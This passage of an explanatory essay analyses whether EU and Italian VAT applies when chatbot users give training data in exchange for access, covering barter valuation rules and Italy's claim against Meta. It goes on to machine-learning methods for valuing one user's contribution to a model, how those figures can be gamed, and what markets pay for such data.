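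The rest of her argument is harder to apply to VAT. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, she thought it would be inconsistent to recognise an exchange of data for services under some consumer laws while letting companies call the same service free under another. Those laws all aim to protect consumers, whereas VAT is a tax on consumption, and the Court has given "consideration" its own meaning in VAT law. Her point that users may not know what their data is worth is also awkward for a tax authority, because someone who doesn't know that she is paying can hardly have agreed to a price.

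VAT law already accepts that a payment doesn't need to be in money. If the Court follows Medina, Italy will have further support on that point. Italy needs more help with reciprocity and the amount of the payment, but Medina's conclusion about the word "free" didn't require her to analyse VAT or calculate a figure.

### Applying the test to AI services

No tax authority or court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company owes VAT when it provides access in exchange for training data, so any answer relies on analogy. It is fairly clear that AI developers are businesses for VAT purposes, because they sell subscriptions. Rama, drawing on the tax scholar Giorgio Beretta, classes a chatbot's replies as electronically supplied services because no employee has to intervene in each reply. Italy could therefore tax a supply to an Italian consumer wherever the company has its offices.

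If a tenant asks OpenAI for a letter about her boiler, OpenAI needs her request to write the letter, just as a tailor needs a customer's measurements to make a suit. The request isn't a payment merely because OpenAI receives it. If she pays with anything, it is with permission to use the conversation for another purpose, such as training.

But she could have refused that permission and still had her letter, so OpenAI isn't supplying the letter in return for it. Giving a thumbs-up is just as voluntary. A user who switches training off is like the people who listened to Mr Tolsma and walked on without paying.

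VAT law looks at economic reality as well as contracts, so a tax authority could object that most people never open the settings menu. But even an obscure setting is free to use, and the authority would need to show that access really depends on users giving permission. Rama suggests that the free tiers of ChatGPT and Claude may belong with services that vary according to users' data choices. This seems wrong for training, because the free and paid versions differ because of payment, and users of either can refuse training without losing functions.

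Google is more exposed to a VAT claim with the Gemini app, where users who refuse training lose their saved history and other functions. This is close to the reduced service in Working Paper 1118. Google could reply that the losses are technical, since it can't display a history that it hasn't kept. That explains why it needs to store the chats but not why it needs to train on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic let users keep their history without agreeing to training. A tax authority could therefore argue that Google supplies those functions partly in return for training data, though it would struggle to value a saved history.

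A free tier that *requires* users to allow training would be even more exposed to VAT, especially beside a paid tier that doesn't. Suppose an AI company charged Italian consumers €20 a month for a chatbot that never trained on their chats, and offered the same chatbot free to those who allowed training. The company would give up the €20 only in return for that permission, and users who refused would have to pay. Rama considers a choice between money and data the strongest case for taxation. Google has roughly this arrangement for developers who use its Gemini API, but not for those in the EU.

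Of the arrangements that AI companies offer today, credits for shared data pass the test most easily, so they are probably the most exposed to VAT. OpenAI gives an organisation free tokens because it shares its traffic, and the organisation shares its traffic to get the tokens. Either side can end the arrangement, but while it lasts each performance depends on the other. The tokens also have a list price. A discount for sharing data could count too. In *Naturally Yours Cosmetics*, a company charged a retailer less than the wholesale price in return for help with a sales promotion, and the Court treated the reduction as evidence of what that help was worth.

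### When the user is a business

The schemes that are easiest to tax may produce little revenue, because most of their participants are businesses. A software firm that sells access to its traffic itself makes a supply, like the translator who rates replies in exchange for a subscription, so both sides of the barter can be taxable. The 2018 guideline would not exempt the firm, because the firm uses staff and equipment to carry on a trade.

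Suppose a firm in Milan receives tokens worth €1,000 from an OpenAI company in Ireland, in return for data that both sides value at the same amount. Under the usual EU rules for services between businesses in different countries, the customer accounts for the tax. The Milan firm records €220 of VAT on the tokens and, if all its own sales are taxable, deducts the full amount. OpenAI's Irish company does the equivalent for the data at the Irish rate. Both companies have some paperwork, but neither state gains any revenue.

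A consumer can't deduct VAT, and neither can a business to the extent that its sales are exempt, as most sales of insurance and medical care are. If an Italian insurer took the same €1,000 of tokens for exempt claims work, it would owe €220 of VAT in cash, even though it had paid no cash for the service.

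## How would the taxable amount be set?

The insurer in the last example could calculate its VAT because both sides had valued the exchange at €1,000. Meta and its users never agreed on a figure, and a free chatbot's terms don't usually name one either. If a court decided that VAT was due on these exchanges, it would still have to determine the taxable amount before applying the 22% rate.

### The EU rule for barter

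The VAT Directive has no separate rule for payment in kind, so the general rule applies: the taxable amount is everything the supplier obtains in return for what it supplies. Working Paper 1107 (April 2025), by European Commission staff, explains how the Court of Justice applies this rule to barter. The value is "subjective", meaning the value the supplier itself puts on what it receives, and it must match what the supplier is prepared to spend to get it. An estimate based on objective criteria, such as a valuer's opinion of the market price, does not count.

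Suppose a restaurant gives a photographer dinner in return for pictures of its food. The dinner sells for €80 and costs €30 to make, and the photographer usually charges €200 for the pictures. Under the EU rule, the taxable amount depends on how much the restaurant was prepared to spend on the pictures, and the best evidence of that is the €30 it spent on the dinner.

The Court reasoned this way in *Empire Stores* (1994), the case about gifts for people who introduced new customers. It valued the introductions at the price the company had paid for the gifts. In *Bertelsmann* (2001), where another company rewarded introductions with goods, the Court added the cost of delivery because the company had also paid that to get the introductions.

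In *Direktor Na Direktsia v Orfey Balgaria Eood* (2012), usually called *Orfey*, private landowners gave a company the right to build on their land in return for construction work. Bulgarian law taxed such exchanges at market value. The Court held that a country cannot use market value when the two sides are unconnected, and that taxpayers can rely on the directive's general rule in national courts.

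### Open-market value

Open-market value, which Italian law calls normal value, is what an independent customer would have to pay for the same thing under fair competition. The directive lets countries use it instead of the actual payment only to prevent tax evasion or avoidance between connected parties, such as relatives or an employer and employee. Even then, they can use it in only three situations, all involving a party that cannot deduct all its VAT.

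One of the three cases covers a customer who pays less than market value and has no full right to deduct. Consumers cannot deduct VAT, so Italy could have used market value for many consumer barters if it could show that the parties were connected. It asked the VAT Committee whether barter itself could count as a "legal tie". Italy argued that people who barter usually already have a relationship, such as a tenant who does work on a property in return for lower rent. The Commission's staff rejected the idea because it would treat everyone who barters as connected. A Meta employee with a Facebook account might have the necessary tie, but few other users would.

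Italy asked its question while it was pursuing social networks. The question did not mention them, but Della Valle (2025), in *Zero price market e consenso al trattamento dei dati personali*, thinks the timing was no coincidence.

Market value would also be hard to determine. Facebook's main rivals charge users no money, so a customer looking for a similar service would normally pay nothing. If no comparable service exists, the directive sets the value at no less than the supplier's full cost.

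### The supplier's costs

Italy wants to tax the platforms on what it costs them to provide the service, according to Ashurst and Alvarez & Marsal. Working Paper 1107 gives this some support. The Commission's staff read *Empire Stores* and *Bertelsmann* as making the supplier's total costs the taxable amount when payment is in kind. They accept that working out those costs requires a detailed examination, but businesses already have to make similar calculations, for example when an owner takes goods out of the business for private use. In *Finanzamt X* (2024), which concerned such a calculation, the Court included indirect costs such as financing, whether or not the company had paid VAT on them.

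This method works well when a company buys a gift to reward a particular introduction. Meta buys nothing for a new user, and one more account adds very little to its costs. Most of its spending goes on servers, engineers and buildings that serve all users, and some goes on selling advertisements. Della Valle argues that dividing the total among users confuses a single transaction with the company's whole business model.

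Costs can also vary independently of the data's value. If an AI developer halves its computing costs, its taxable amount falls, even though it receives the same conversations. A user who generates long reports all day costs more to serve than one who asks short questions, but her requests may be no more useful for training. If the developer offers free access partly to attract future subscribers, only some of its spending is for data.

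### The price of a subscription

The tax scholar Stevanato, whom Della Valle cites, has suggested using the price of a subscription under which the platform does not use personal data for advertising. This fits the subjective rule quite well. If a company gives up €10 in fees to get someone's data, it seems prepared to spend €10 on it. The price is also easy to look up.

Subscription prices may be a poor guide to the value of user data. The Commission's staff warned in Working Paper 1118 that a subscription may only remove advertisements and leave the use of data unchanged. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions are no better as a guide, because training is on by default for paying users too. A court would need to compare the prices of two versions of a service that differed only in how the company used data.

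Even with two such versions, the company gives up the fee only if the user would otherwise have paid it. Suppose a subscription costs €240 a year and one free user in ten would have bought it. The company then gives up an average of €24 per free user, not €240.

A blog post summarised in VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee* proposes the platform's average revenue per user as another possible measure, alongside costs. But that revenue comes from advertisers, while the legal test is what Meta would pay for the data. Stevanato's objection also applies, that data is only one of the things that produce a platform's revenue, along with its patents, algorithms and engineers.

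### How Italy changed its rule

Until the end of 2025, Italian law taxed each side of a barter on the normal value of what that side supplied. According to an Italian Senate dossier, the European Commission had objected to this rule in a procedure dating from 2022, because it departed from the Court's case law.

From 1 January, the budget law for 2026 replaced normal value with all costs attributable to the supply. Andersen's *Novità in materia di IVA* explains that the change was made because a supplier's costs are what it is prepared to pay, in goods or services, for what it gets back. The government expected to lose €15.25 million a year in revenue because normal value can be higher than costs.

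Businesses complained about the new rule. *Legge n. 88 del 22 maggio 2026* (2026), by Italy's main employers' federation, Confindustria, objects that the rule did not make clear which costs to count, and that costs did not properly reflect the value of what the two sides exchanged. DLA Piper's *Barter transactions* (2026) also mentions worries about business confidentiality and the lack of transitional rules for existing contracts.

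In March 2026 the government issued Decree-Law 38/2026, which kept the cost rule but limited it to contracts made or renewed since 1 January. Parliament rewrote the rule when it converted the decree into law in May. Under the final text, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia fiscale ed economica* (2026), the taxable amount is now the monetary value of the goods or services "as determined by the contract", but it cannot be lower than the costs attributable to each side's supply at the time of the exchange. The new wording took effect on 23 May 2026 and applies to contracts made or renewed since 1 January.

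The new rule works well when a contract names a sum. xAI's offer of $150 in monthly credits for sharing data, had it been open to Italian firms, would have given the tax authorities a figure to start from. But the terms of the services that Italy most wants to tax, such as social networks, usually describe the account as free or give no value, so the minimum would apply and the taxable amount would again depend on costs.

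It is unclear which costs count towards the minimum. DLA Piper reports that Assonime, which represents Italian joint-stock companies, would include only costs on which the company paid VAT. That would leave out salaries, a large expense for an AI developer. *Finanzamt X* suggests that costs without VAT count too, although it concerned a different article of the directive. Confindustria wants companies to adjust old costs for later changes in value. A developer could then count an outdated model at its current value instead of what it cost to train.

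The minimum may conflict with EU law. A company could show that it valued users' data at less than the cost of serving them, because it mainly hoped to turn them into subscribers. If the company and its users are unconnected, *Orfey* suggests that Italy should tax that lower value.

The amendments do not apply to 2015 to 2021, the years in dispute with Meta. For contracts made before 2026, the law protects taxpayers who followed the old rules until 23 May 2026, and it rules out refunds of tax already settled. Italian courts will therefore start from normal value. Under the old law, the normal value of a service with no comparable was the cost of providing it. Italy can therefore argue for a cost-based value without relying on the 2026 changes, and Alvarez & Marsal reported in July 2025 that it was already doing so. If Italy used a market price instead, Meta could cite *Orfey*.

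The new rule covers contracts made or renewed since January 2026, but the protection for older contracts ended on 23 May, so it isn't clear which rule now applies to an account opened in 2012. If the user has since accepted updated terms, a court might decide that this renewed the contract.

### Working back from the claim against Meta

Italy's claim gives a rough idea of how much it thinks each account was worth. VAT of €887.6 million at 22% implies a taxable amount of about €4.03 billion. Prosecutors put the amount slightly lower, at €3.99 billion. Over seven years, €4.03 billion averages about €576 million a year.

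If Meta had an average of 35 million Italian users, the taxable amount would be €16.47 per user per year, and the VAT on that would be €3.62. The user count is a round number for illustration, not a figure from Meta or the tax authorities. With 30 million users, the taxable amount would be €19.21 each, and with 40 million it would be €14.41.

An even spread probably understates the later years. Prosecutors earlier calculated €220 million of VAT for 2021 alone, which implies a taxable amount of €1 billion, or €28.57 per user on the same assumption.

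If Italy based its claim on costs, the €16.47 is an estimate of what Meta spent on each user, and that user's data may have been worth much more or less. The price of the subscription that Meta introduced in Europe in 2023 gives a figure roughly six times as high. The subscription cost €9.99 a month, or €119.88 a year, which is about €98 before Italian VAT.

All these tax figures treat VAT as an extra on top of the taxable amount, but Meta could argue that the value already includes it. In *Tulică and Plavoşin*, which TaxLive summarises, two sides had agreed a price without mentioning VAT. The Court held that the price must include the tax if the seller cannot recover it from the buyer. Meta can hardly send its users a bill for 2015. On this approach the tax is 22/122 of the value instead of 22/100:

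€4.03 billion × 22 ÷ 122 = about €728 million

Meta would owe around €160 million less. Italy could reply that the case concerned an agreed price, and Meta and its users never agreed one. Meta still seems to have the better argument, at least if the taxable amount is meant to reflect what it was prepared to spend, because any VAT it had to pay would have been part of the cost of getting the data.

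### The same calculation for a chatbot

All the numbers in this hypothetical example are assumptions. An Italian woman uses a free chatbot and lets the company train on her chats. She sends it 1,500 messages a year, and each reply costs the company €0.004 in computing, or €6 in total. Her share of the company's other costs, such as staff, buildings and financing, is another €6. The company also sells an otherwise identical chatbot that never trains on users' chats, for €20 a month.

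| Method | Value per year | Tax if VAT is added on top | Tax if the value includes VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, computing only | €6 | €1.32 | €1.08 |
| Costs, with a share of overheads | €12 | €2.64 | €2.16 |
| Price of the subscription without training | €240 | €52.80 | €43.28 |

The subscription method produces 20 times as much tax as the full-cost method for the same user and the same chats. A consumer price in the EU normally includes VAT, so the last column applies to the subscription. With a million such users, the company would owe about €2.2 million a year under the full-cost method, or €43 million under the subscription method.

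The cost figure depends heavily on which costs are counted. Leaving out overheads halves it, and adding a share of the model's training cost could make it several times larger. The subscription figure assumes that every free user would otherwise have paid €240, which is very unlikely.

### Is one user's data worth anything?

Della Valle objects to all these methods on the more basic ground that personal data is valuable only when it covers enough people to be statistically useful. Meta would not pay anything for one particular user's consent, so under the subjective rule that consent is worth zero. Tax authorities cannot estimate a value instead, because the Court excludes values based on objective criteria. Without a value that can be reliably converted into money, there is no payment to tax.

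He finds indirect support in IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, which lets a company record such an asset only if it expects future benefits from it. The benefits from a single user's data are highly uncertain. This is fairly weak evidence, because accounting rules also keep many valuable things off the balance sheet, such as a brand that a company has built itself.

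Companies value users in aggregate. If each person's data were worth nothing, the data of 35 million people would be worth nothing too, and Meta would not spend billions on attracting them. It offers accounts to everyone because it expects their combined data to more than cover the expense. The total can be divided among users in several ways, but having to choose one doesn't make the total zero.

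People also pay for things that are worth little individually. Suppose a research company gives a €5 mug to each of 100,000 people who fill in a questionnaire. No single completed questionnaire changes the results noticeably, but the company is prepared to spend €5 on each one. Under *Empire Stores*, €5 would be the taxable amount for each mug.

Della Valle could answer that the research company bought each mug for one questionnaire, whereas Meta never decided to spend €16 on a particular user. The legal dispute is therefore largely about whether an average cost can count as the value that Meta itself put on each user's data. Italy needs the courts to accept that it can, while Meta will say that an average is the kind of estimate the Court has ruled out.

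## How can one user's contribution to a model be measured?

Della Valle's claim that one user's data is worth nothing is partly a technical one. Machine-learning researchers have studied for years how much a single example or contributor improves a trained model. They measure the improvement in points on a test, not in euros, and their methods can produce very different results for the same data.

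### Leave-one-out and Data Shapley

The most direct method is to train the model twice, once with a user's data and once without it. Researchers call the difference the leave-one-out value:

leave-one-out value of user i = V(D) − V(D without i)

D is all the training data, and V(D) is the score a model trained on D gets on a chosen test. If a model scores 70 with the tenant's chats and 69.9 without them, her chats contribute 0.1 points.

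Suppose users A and B supply identical data to a model and user C supplies different data. Having A's data, B's data or both raises the model's score by 6 points, and C's data adds 4 more, for a total of 10. Removing only A's data doesn't lower the score, because B's copy remains, and the same is true if only B's is removed. The leave-one-out values are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so nobody gets credit for the other 6 points.

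Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If two users each supply half of a set of translations, and each half is useless alone, removing either half eliminates the whole gain from the set. Each user would then get credit for all of that gain.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed Data Shapley, which averages a user's contribution across all the sets of data she could join. They took the formula from game theory. With n users, it is:

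Shapley value of user i = sum, over every set S of the other users, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

The second bracket is the gain when user i joins the set S. The first bracket is a weight, in which |S| is the number of users in S and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). If all n users arrived in a random order, the weight would be the probability that exactly the users in S came before i. The Shapley value is therefore the gain a user brings on arrival, averaged over every possible order.

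For user A, the calculation has four parts:

| Users already present | Weight | Gain when A joins | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 6 | 1 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

A and B each have a Shapley value of 3. C's is 4 because C adds 4 points no matter who is already included. The three values sum to the full 10 points.

Ghorbani and Zou show that this is the only formula, apart from a constant multiplier, that meets three conditions: data that never changes the score has zero value, two users who always contribute equally have equal values, and a user's value on two tests together is the sum of her values on each.

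The example helps to explain the dispute over Meta, because it shows that users' data can be valuable as a whole even when each person's data has a leave-one-out value of zero. The company could do without A's data or B's data, but it would lose 6 points if it did without both. With a thousand identical users instead of two, each would still have a leave-one-out value of zero, and a Shapley value of 0.006. The Shapley value is one rule for sharing a joint gain, so it does not establish that A's data is "really" worth 3. Someone could reasonably prefer another rule, such as giving all 6 points to whichever user supplied the data first.

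### Why exact values are out of reach

To calculate exact Shapley values, a company would have to train a model on every possible set of users. Three users form 7 sets, 20 users form more than a million, and 300 users form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even leave-one-out values take a lot of computation, because each user requires another training run. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) needed about four days on one processor to train GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. At that rate, leave-one-out values for 1,000 users would take the same processor about 11 years.

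Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by sampling. They put the contributors in a random order, add their data one contributor at a time, retrain the model after each addition and record the change in the score. Once further additions barely change the score, they stop and treat the remaining contributors' gains as zero. They repeat this with new random orders and average each contributor's gains. In a test with mislabelled data, they found the errors sooner with these values than with leave-one-out. But every addition still requires a training run, so the method suits only small models.

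Ghorbani and Zou also valued groups of people, using medical data from 22 health centres across the UK. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age is the best predictor of the disease in the general population, but it differed little between Nottingham's healthy and diagnosed patients. A payment scheme would have to decide how to treat negative values, since few people would share their data if they might be billed for it.

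### Estimates from gradients

Influence functions estimate a leave-one-out value without any retraining. They use gradients, which describe how a model's error on an example responds to small changes in its weights. During training, each example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on it. The basic formula is:

influence = g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(train)

Here g(train) is the gradient for a training example, such as the tenant's letter, and g(test) is the gradient for a test question. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse converts g(train) into an estimate of how far the letter shifts the weights. If that shift reduces the error on the test question, the letter gets credit.

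A model with billions of weights has gradients with billions of entries, and H has the square of that number. TRAK, a 2023 method, therefore uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. LoGra compresses the gradients one layer at a time, which takes less memory. Both methods go through the training data once to build an index of compressed gradients, which can be reused for many test questions.

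*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the storage and computing time that influence methods need. For GPT2-small, LoGra's most accurate index took up 575 gibibytes, and LoGra scored 487 test items with it in about three and a half minutes. EK-FAC, an influence method that recomputes the gradients each time, was more accurate but took 20 hours. LoRIF compresses the index further, and the researchers ran it on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. For fine-tuning data like this, which includes much of what a company might take from chats, storage and computing time are no longer the main obstacle.

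In-Run Data Shapley, from Wang and colleagues, calculates credit while the model is training. A model learns in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. At every step, the method compares each example's gradient with the gradient for a test example:

contribution of an example = sum, over the steps that use it, of learning rate × [g(train) · g(test)]

A training example earns credit if it pushes the model's weights in the same direction as the test item does. The simple version of this method takes almost no longer than ordinary training. A more precise version also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch, so that copies share their credit, and takes about twice as long. Estimates of how one training step changed the model's performance were generally off by less than 10% with the simple version and less than 4% with the precise one.

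Wang and colleagues found that about 16% of the texts in a well-known training collection had negative values. When they removed those texts and retrained, the new model reached the same performance in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the method can find harmful data in bulk, though it doesn't show that each text's value is accurate.

The original method also assumes a simple training procedure, stochastic gradient descent. Most developers instead use Adam, which adjusts each step according to earlier steps. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated values by retraining under both procedures and found almost no relationship between the two sets of values (a correlation of 0.06), so the same example can be valuable under one procedure and nearly worthless under the other. Their corrected version of the method matched the step-by-step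 changes in performance with a correlation above 0.99 and ran at about 95% of normal training speed.

In-Run Data Shapley measures the effect an example had when the model trained on it, which is different from what would have happened without it. If the model trains on A's data early and on B's identical data much later, A will probably get most of the credit, because the model has little left to learn from B's data. The company also has to choose its test questions before training starts, or save copies of the model during training.

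### Valuing preference data

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) values nine sources of preference data, including ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. Exact values would have required 511 training runs, one for each combination of sources, but the researchers needed only nine.

Researchers trained a separate model on each source and measured how much this changed the log probability of each possible reply. They added up these changes to estimate the effect of training on several sources together. In theory, this estimate is exact if training is perfect. When the researchers trained models on several sources to check, the estimates differed from those models by at most twice the difference between repeated runs of the same training.

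The researchers then calculated Shapley values using three reward models as judges. The results were broadly consistent, but ShareGPT and one other source stood out, particularly under one judge. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which applies influence functions to individual comparisons, also stresses that the results depend on the examples used for checking.

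Tamine and colleagues' method is practical for nine datasets, but a company could not use it for a million users because it would need a separate model for each one. Most users would also have too few chats to train a model on.

### What happens when the data is really removed

The best check on an estimate is to remove the data, retrain the model and compare the actual effect with the estimated one. Most researchers report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the effects of different removals correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the real one.

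| Model | Data removed | Rank correlation with the retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small (Li and colleagues) | Random subsets | LoGra 0.31, LoRIF 0.34, EK-FAC 0.39 |
| GPT2-small, on 1,024 examples (Li and colleagues) | One example at a time | LoGra 0.36, LoRIF 0.40 |

Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are useful for finding examples worth inspecting, but basing pay on them would rank many people in the wrong order. The single-example test is also closest to the case of one user, and the researchers had to compare 50 pairs of training runs to measure the effect of each removal.

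*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is far more accurate than earlier methods. It works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how the final result would respond to a slight change in the weight given to each example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results, while earlier methods did no better than chance. On a small image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods.

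MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction, and each pass takes about as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring combinations of test questions, and tests this method on a language model with 92 million weights. The compute required may matter less for payments than for research. A company that paid users according to one overall score would need only one pass, because the score is itself a combination of test questions.

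But MAGIC estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member alone, so even an excellent estimate keeps leave-one-out's flaw. In the three-user example, A and B each have a value of zero, so MAGIC would predict that the company could drop both without loss, when it would really lose 6 points. Random removals of 1% rarely expose this problem because they seldom take out every copy of anything.

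*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant data lowers the accuracy of attribution for language models. This is a problem for chat logs, since thousands of people ask for nearly the same letter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled selections of data and found that the examples three methods had marked as influential were relevant on average, though the share that was relevant varied by setting. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because changes in a model's weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

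Few researchers can afford to check attribution methods thoroughly. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that research therefore also relies on indirect tests, such as whether a method selects good training data. The retraining check in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) covered only four test samples.

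### The choice of test and the luck of the run

The value of a user's data depends on the test the company chooses. The boiler letter may help a model with everyday writing but not with programming. Even choices that look technical can change how much each user is paid. If the company in the three-user example squared all its scores, the models would stay in the same order, so it would still choose the same one. But C's share of the total would rise from 40% to 48%, while A's and B's would each fall from 30% to 26%.

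Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found large effects of this sort in real datasets. Among other choices, they varied the size below which a set of data counts as too small to train a model. In a dataset about credit, this alone could change the median person's payout by about five times the average payout, and some people's by up to 15 times. Each option was defensible, and a biased valuer could, with little extra effort, search for the one that favoured a particular group. Leave-one-out is more robust in one respect, because rescaling the scores does not change its ranking of people.

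Chance also affects the measurement, because developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions and TRAK varied considerably when only the shuffling changed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by predicting how data affects the whole range of models that training could produce. MAGIC avoids the problem by holding every random choice fixed. This gives a definite answer about one model, but a user's payment would then depend partly on where her chats fell in the random order.

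The value of a user's data can also change long after she supplies it. If a fourth user arrives with the same data as C, C's Shapley value falls from 4 to 2 and C's leave-one-out value falls to 0. Similarly, the tenant's chats would tend to lose value as other tenants asked about their boilers. The company would also need new figures for each model it trained, so a tax authority would have to choose which date and model to use for the valuation.

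### How users and companies could game the figures

If payments depended on Shapley values, user A could open a second account and submit the same data again. The 6 points would then be shared among three copies, so A would collect 4 and B only 2, although the model would be no better. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when additional data brings diminishing returns, a contributor never loses by copying in this way. Under leave-one-out, a rival could eliminate C's payment by submitting a duplicate of C's data.

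Contributors can also gain by splitting their data between accounts. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two contributors whose data is useful only in combination, so each gets half the value. If one of them divides her data between two accounts, and all three parts are necessary, each account gets a third and she collects two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent people from gaining through false identities. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call a similar trick by groups a "shell company attack" and propose a formula that resists it when the data stays the same.

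Burnat and Davidson defend against copying by grouping similar examples into clusters and valuing each cluster as a unit. In their tests, cheats who submitted copies or near-copies received 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with clustering. Clustering does not catch people who split their data into dissimilar parts. To catch them, a company would need evidence about who owns each account. Honest tenants also write very similar letters, so the company would have to decide how to divide a cluster's value among thousands of real people.

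Companies have their own reasons to influence the result. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to pay authors according to attribution scores. The researchers trained a very small language model on 20 books, 15 that earned payments and 5 that the company could use for free. At first, the paid authors received 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the paid books while making it partly unlearn the free ones. The paid authors' share fell to 26 cents when measured with TRAK and 60 cents with LoGra.

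This happens because the methods tend to give higher scores to examples with large gradients, and a model has larger gradients on text it has learned badly. The more thoroughly it learns an author's book, the less credit the book may get. The attack reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text from 68% to 48%, although an AI judge recognised their style more often than before. Extra training on the authors' books alone cut their pay by only 7% to 9%, but a company could do that for ordinary reasons, without intending to reduce what it owed.

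Users would struggle to detect any of this. To check her figure, the tenant would need the model, the test and the training data, which includes other people's private chats. *ZK-Value* (2026) offers a partial solution in which the operator of a data marketplace publishes a cryptographic proof that its Shapley scores are consistent with data that the contributors and the buyer committed to in advance. Each contributor sees only her own scores. The proof shows that the operator did the calculation correctly, but the choice of test could still be unfair.

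### Tax returns, royalties and rough splits

A figure on a tax return should be about the same whoever calculates it. None of these methods achieves that for a single user, because using a different test, changing the order of training or adding similar data can change the result severalfold. They also measure a user's contribution in test points, whereas the EU rule for barter depends on what the company was prepared to spend.

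The standard for a royalty is lower, since the parties to a contract can choose a method and accept its errors. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) judges that methods which need little computation and compare training text with a model's output are probably not accurate enough to set compensation. Gradient-based methods account for what the model learned, but the company that pays can partly control their results. A royalty that varied with each author's score would therefore need an outside auditor with access to the training run, and rules about which test to use. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attributing value to whole datasets is technically simplest, for example by paying whenever a developer uses them for training.

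A company could realistically divide the credit for a model's improvement roughly among a few large groups, such as users' chats, comparisons by paid annotators, synthetic data, licensed text and automatic checks. These five groups form 31 combinations, so the company could train a small model on each combination and calculate the Shapley values directly. Each group is large enough that removing it has a visible effect, and users cannot gain by opening extra accounts if the company treats all users as one group. *ANML* (2026) reports that judging contributors by all their data worked three to four times better than judging each example separately, because quality problems usually affect everything a source supplies.

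Such a split would still depend on the test, and it might be different for a large model than for a small one. To account for the choice of test, the company could use several and report a range, such as 5% to 15% for users' chats. Any rule for dividing that share among individual users would be a convention, such as an equal amount for each person who allowed training.

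## What do markets and users say the data is worth?

Even if a company accepts that users' chats deserve 10% of the credit for a better model, it has to put a price on the improvement to work out what the chats are worth. Prices for similar data offer some guidance. Developers already buy text, ratings and recordings, and researchers have asked people what they would want for their own data. The figures range from about $1 to almost $1,000 for a year of one person's data.

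### Licences for user-written text

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has the best-known licences. In February 2024 it announced that Google would pay $60 million a year for its content, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). An agreement with OpenAI followed in May, worth an estimated $70 million a year according to Asianet Newsable.

These are large sums, but Reddit has many users. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* reports that the company took in $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $762 million from advertising. The other $43 million came from content licences and products that Reddit sells directly to users. At that rate, these other sources would bring in $172 million a year, which is $1.32 for each of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users, or 33 cents for each of its 514.6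 million weekly users.

The tenant could have posted her boiler question on Reddit. Reddit threads and chat logs both contain real problems in people's own words, and both record how readers reacted to the answers. But people wrote most of the answers on Reddit, so a model can learn new information from them, while the answers in a chat log come from a model. Reddit posts are also public, so part of the fee probably buys legal certainty about text that a developer could otherwise copy from the web. Google and OpenAI can also use the posts in search features and ChatGPT's answers, which has little to do with training.

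The price of Reddit's data may soon change. mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a personal page that quotes the company's filings, puts the revenue still to come from existing contracts at $62.4 million at the end of September 2026. In July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described a fall in Reddit's shares on reports that it would let the Google agreement lapse. The shares then fell 21% when Reddit announced its results without any new licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Analysts at Wells Fargo had forecast $550 million from AI deals. Because there are so few buyers and expectations differ so much, Reddit's past fees are an unreliable guide to the price of anyone else's text.

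### What developers pay people to produce

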